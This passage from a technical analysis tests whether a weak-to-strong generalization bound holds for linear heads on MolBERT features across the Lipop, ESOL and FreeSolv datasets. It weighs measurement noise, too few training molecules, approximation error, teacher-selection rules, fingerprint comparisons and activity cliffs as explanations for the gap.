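| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 9.51 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 6.76 | 10.45 |

The student error exceeds the bound in all 24 cases, by 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL and 0.1 to 6.5 on FreeSolv. Four of the eight bounds on ESOL and one on FreeSolv are negative.

Neither can happen under the theorem's conditions, because the bound is at least the student error, which cannot be negative. For an unrestricted linear head, the bound equals the student error. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms in their Theorem 2 are not negligible here. The negative value on FreeSolv is weak evidence by itself, because its standard deviation over the three splits is 1.03. The lowest value on ESOL, −0.89, has a standard deviation of 0.43.

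Charikar and colleagues also write that the misfit accurately characterizes the gain on all three datasets. The excess is the misfit minus the gain, so their description fits Lipop well. On ESOL, however, the excess is about as large as the student errors. Gain and misfit may still rise together there, but a researcher who used the misfit to estimate the gain would be far off.

### Why measurement noise does not explain the excess

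The labels treated as true here are measurements, which contain errors. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a paper on predicting solubility, models a measured value as the true value plus independent noise. If the noise averages zero, it adds its variance, σ², to every model's expected error on new molecules. It does not change the misfit, which compares the outputs of two models. Noise therefore adds σ² to both sides of the theorem's inequality, so the inequality holds for the measured errors, on average, exactly when it holds for the true ones. Noise makes a negative bound even harder to explain, because removing σ² from the weak error would push the bound further below zero. Noise in the teacher's training labels does not affect whether the theorem applies, since the theorem allows any teacher.

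On a finite test set of n molecules, the noise does not cancel completely, and it typically shifts the measured gain by about 2σ√(misfit/n). *Are we fitting data or noise?* (Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin, 2024) estimates σ at 0.34 log units for the lipophilicity data. With 420 test molecules and a misfit of, say, 0.25, the shift is typically below 0.02, which is too small to explain most of the excess on Lipop.

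Noise also makes up only a small part of the students' errors on Lipop, since σ² is about 0.12 and the errors are all above 1. Estimates for solubility vary. Crusius and colleagues put σ at 0.56 (σ² = 0.31) for AqSolDB, a larger collection of solubilities from many sources. *SC3* (2026) compares independent measurements of the same compound in the same solvent and finds a root-mean-square difference of 0.36. Half the square of that difference gives a σ² of about 0.06, though the measurements disagreed most in water. Even the higher estimate is less than a quarter of the smallest student error on ESOL.

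The argument requires errors that are independent of the molecule. If a method always gives values that are too high for one family of compounds, that bias becomes part of the target the models are scored against, and it may well lie outside the strong class.

### Too few molecules for 768 features

A linear head on MolBERT has 769 weights, including the constant. *A Resource Paper for Molecular Machine Learning Benchmarking* gives the usual split for these datasets as 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation and testing. That leaves about 3,360 training molecules for Lipop, 902 for ESOL and 514 for FreeSolv. FreeSolv has fewer training molecules than the head has weights, so the head can typically fit every weak label exactly in many different ways.

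To see what this does to the inequality, suppose the target is realizable. Let s be the exact projection of the teacher and ŝ the head that training found on the available molecules. Since w − s is uncorrelated with everything in V, the misfit on new molecules is

d(ŝ, w) = d(s, w) + d(ŝ, s)

The shortage of data raises the misfit by d(ŝ, s) and lowers the bound by the same amount. If the random errors in ŝ favour no direction, the student error also rises by d(ŝ, s) on average, so the excess is 2d(ŝ, s).

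For the ESOL teacher with 96 features, a sampling error d(ŝ, s) of 1.14 would produce the excess of 2.28. In that case, the bound and the student error would both be 0.25 with unlimited molecules, and the shortage of molecules would have lowered the bound to −0.89 and raised the student error to 1.39. The same calculation gives a positive error for the exact projection in all 24 cases, so a realizable target and too few molecules could explain the whole table.

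The required sampling errors are also plausible in size. The standard calculation for Gaussian features gives a d(ŝ, s) of about 0.3 times the exact projection's misfit for Lipop and nearly 6 times that misfit for ESOL. The excess on Lipop would then require misfits between 0.06 and 0.29. This estimate is rough because the teacher's labels are not random noise and gradient descent may have stopped before the best fit. Stopping early usually reduces the sampling error but adds bias.

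### A target outside the linear class

With unlimited data, the excess would equal 2E[w′t′], twice the average product of the part of the teacher that the student cannot copy and the part of the target that it cannot express. The approximation error must then be at least

excess² / (4 × misfit)

Charikar and colleagues report the misfit only in plots. The largest excess on Lipop is 0.17, which would require ε to be at least 0.04 if the misfit were 0.2, but only 0.015 if it were 0.5. A target very close to the strong class could therefore produce the Lipop results even with enough data.

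This explanation is less plausible on ESOL. With the 96-feature teacher and a misfit of 2, ε would have to be at least 0.65, whereas Fabian and colleagues reached a squared error of about 0.30 with a nonlinear head on the same frozen features. A linear head could be that much worse, but the small number of molecules can explain the excess without that assumption. The excess is also smallest as a fraction of the student error on the dataset with the most molecules. Three datasets with three different properties can't establish a pattern, but the shortage of data is probably the main cause on ESOL and FreeSolv. On Lipop, either cause would be enough to explain the excess.

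A difference between the training and test molecules is a less likely explanation. ChemBench, the collection from which Charikar and colleagues took their splits, divides these three datasets at random, so the two sets differ only by chance. The student may, however, have trained on the same molecules as its teacher, in which case its training labels were closer to the measurements than the teacher's predictions for new molecules are. By the Gaussian calculation, a 96-feature head fitted to 514 molecules has about one and a half times as much loss on new molecules as on the training molecules. This would matter most on FreeSolv and very little on Lipop.

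### Choosing a teacher by weak error minus misfit

On these datasets, Charikar and colleagues tested their rule of choosing the teacher with the smallest value of weak error minus misfit. The rule can work even when the guarantee fails, as long as the excess does not vary too much between teachers.

On Lipop and ESOL, the rule selects the teacher with 96 features, which produced the best student. On FreeSolv, it selects the teacher with 32 features, whose student has an error of 5.00. The 64-feature teacher produced the best student there, with an error of 3.84, and two other teachers also produced better students than the selected one. Across all eight teachers, the rank correlation between the bound and the student error is 0.93 on Lipop, 0.64 on ESOL and 0.57 on FreeSolv.

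These results give little reason to prefer the proposed rule to the simpler one of always choosing the teacher with the most features. The simpler rule leads to the same choice on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with a student error of 4.78. It also requires no labels, whereas the proposed rule needs true labels to estimate the weak error. On FreeSolv, a researcher who used those labels to measure the students directly would have picked the 64-feature teacher. However, the differences on FreeSolv are uncertain, since the student error for the 96-feature teacher has a standard deviation of 2.28 over the splits.

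### What MolBERT's features can predict

None of these experiments gives the error of a linear head trained on true labels, which would have put an upper limit on ε. Fabian and colleagues come closest, because they trained on measured values and used the same ChemBench splits. The table shows the squares of their root-mean-square errors for comparison with the student errors. The support vector machine (SVM) in the first three rows is a nonlinear head.

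| Input and method | ESOL | FreeSolv | Lipop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDKit descriptors, SVM | 0.47 | 2.79 | 0.54 |
| Fingerprint, SVM | 0.81 | 8.27 | 0.59 |
| Frozen MolBERT, SVM | 0.30 | 2.32 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned MolBERT | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Best student on weak labels, linear head | 1.39 | 3.84 | 1.07 |

The frozen features clearly contain much more information about each property than the weakly supervised students used. But unlike the third row, the students had a linear head and learned from weak labels, so the gap combines the approximation error with errors inherited from the teacher. The fourth row adds a new linear layer on top of the network, and BERT-style fine-tuning normally changes the network below that layer too. The large improvement over the SVM on FreeSolv suggests that it did so here.

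For Lipop, we can compare these figures with the size of ε that would guarantee an improvement. According to Crusius and colleagues, noise of 0.34 log units would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.96 with the measurements. This implies a variance of about 1.4 among the molecules, which is also the squared error of always predicting the average. If the 96-feature teacher is no worse than that, its misfit is at most about 0.5, because weak error minus misfit is 0.90. An improvement is guaranteed only if the misfit exceeds 4ε, so ε would have to be below about 0.12. The SVM on frozen features has a squared error of 0.36, or about 0.25 without the noise, and a linear head is unlikely to do better from the same data. But the 0.25 comes from a nonlinear head and includes error from training on only a few thousand molecules, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on ε for linear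 heads. These experiments therefore do not show whether ε is below 0.12.

The solubility estimates depend heavily on the assumed noise. If σ² were 0.31 on ESOL, as on AqSolDB, frozen and fine-tuned MolBERT would both have errors slightly below the noise. *DISSOLVR* advises caution with such results, which can mean that the data are cleaner than assumed or that information has leaked between the training and test sets. Either way, subtracting a noise estimate taken from another dataset cannot show that ε is zero.

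MolBERT learned to predict RDKit's descriptors during pretraining, which gives some reason to expect that linear heads on its representation can fit many of them, and their weighted sums, with a small ε. *Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction* (2026) tests another family of models this way, fitting linear heads for 17 basic descriptors to frozen features. The best pretraining recipe differed between its two datasets. Measured properties are harder targets than descriptors. Even a nonlinear head on the descriptors themselves had an error of 0.54 on Lipop, far above the noise.

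### Pretrained features against simple fingerprints

A molecular fingerprint is a list of the small fragments that occur in a molecule, computed by a fixed procedure without learning. The most common kind, ECFP, records the neighbourhood of each atom. If pretraining made most chemical properties predictable with a simple head, pretrained features should easily beat fingerprints.

Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025), in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, compared 24 pretrained networks, including MolBERT, with four fingerprints on 25 classification datasets. They froze every representation and trained logistic regression, random forest and nearest-neighbour classifiers on each. Only one network, CheMeleon, ranked above the ECFP version that counts fragments, and neither showed a definite advantage in further tests on other datasets.

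This conflicts with the table above, where MolBERT beat a fingerprint on all three properties. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Praski and colleagues tested yes-or-no labels, often for toxicity or biological activity, and held out whole groups of molecules that share a skeleton. Fabian and colleagues tested their own model on random splits. The benchmark does not measure ε either, because two of its three classifiers are nonlinear and some of its datasets are small. But it undermines the assumption that a larger pretrained network must have the better representation for a new task, and so be the strong model.

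Other results are more favourable. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) trained linear classifiers to find antibiotics among molecules with unfamiliar skeletons. Average precision, which is higher when the true antibiotics rank near the top, was 0.159 with pretrained features, 0.112 with 217 descriptors and 0.082 with features from the same network before pretraining. Pretraining had made relevant information available to a linear classifier, although 0.159 is still far from the perfect score of 1.

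In the language experiments, fine-tuning the whole network was considerably more accurate than training only a head. This advantage is less reliable for molecules. *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning was often no better than training boosted decision trees on frozen features, and sometimes worse. The class of functions that full fine-tuning can reach always has the smaller approximation error, so the amount of data or the training procedure probably limited its accuracy there.

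In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) show how strongly the number of labels affects such comparisons. They measured R², the share of the variance that a model explains. With 60 labelled molecules, the best chemical model scored 0.63 on FreeSolv, 0.28 on lipophilicity and −4.66 on ESOL, where it was far worse than always predicting the average. We can learn almost nothing about ε from these figures. The researchers could use 10,000 labels for one electronic energy level, which is calculated from quantum mechanics and so has no measurement noise. A chemical model with low-rank fine-tuning reached 0.97 on this task. The approximation error of that class is therefore at most about 3 percent of the variance, but the class is neither linear nor convex.

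General-purpose language models did better with few labels. GPT-6 Astra, given the 60 labelled molecules in its prompt, reached 0.97 on FreeSolv, 0.92 on ESOL and 0.60 on lipophilicity. Some of this performance may come from recall of published values, since general-purpose models made unexpectedly good predictions even when Ostarkov and colleagues shuffled the labels. Theorem 1 does not apply to a prompted model, because it has no head to train on a teacher's labels. Features from Gemini Embedding 2, a general-purpose embedding model, did poorly with the same heads as the chemical models.

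### Similar molecules with very different properties

*The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) studies activity cliffs, which are pairs of compounds with similar structures but very different biological potency. These pairs are a problem for realizability if the representation does not separate the two compounds. Suppose both compounds have the same features, but their potencies differ by 2 log units. Every head gives them the same score, and the best score, halfway between the two potencies, is off by 1 log unit for each compound. If such pairs made up 5 percent of the molecules, ε would be at least 0.05 for any head.

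If the features differ only slightly, a linear head can separate the pair, but only with large weights. For feature vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the weight vector must have a length of at least 14 to produce an output difference of 2, compared with 1.7 at a similarity of 0.3. The target may therefore be realizable for an unrestricted head but not for one with a penalty on large weights, and learning large weights takes more data.

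In *GraphCliff* (2025), two networks trained to predict potency gave the compounds in such pairs similarities near 0.9 to 1.0, whereas ECFP similarities ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0. Even so, the better network predicted the potency of cliff compounds almost as accurately as an SVM on ECFP, with a root-mean-square error of 0.757 compared with 0.751. Pretraining does not clearly help with these molecules. In *A Semi-supervised Molecular Learning Framework for Activity Cliff Estimation* (2026), which covers 30 protein targets, the network GEM did better without pretraining than two other networks did with it.

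*The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* points out that whether a pair counts as a cliff depends on the representation. Two molecules may be nearly identical in one set of features and far apart in another, so a cliff that puts the target outside one strong class may cause no difficulty for another. These studies also concern binding to proteins, where a small change to a molecule can stop it from fitting the protein. Solubility and lipophilicity depend more on the molecule as a whole, so cliffs are probably a smaller obstacle for the three properties in the MolBERT experiment.
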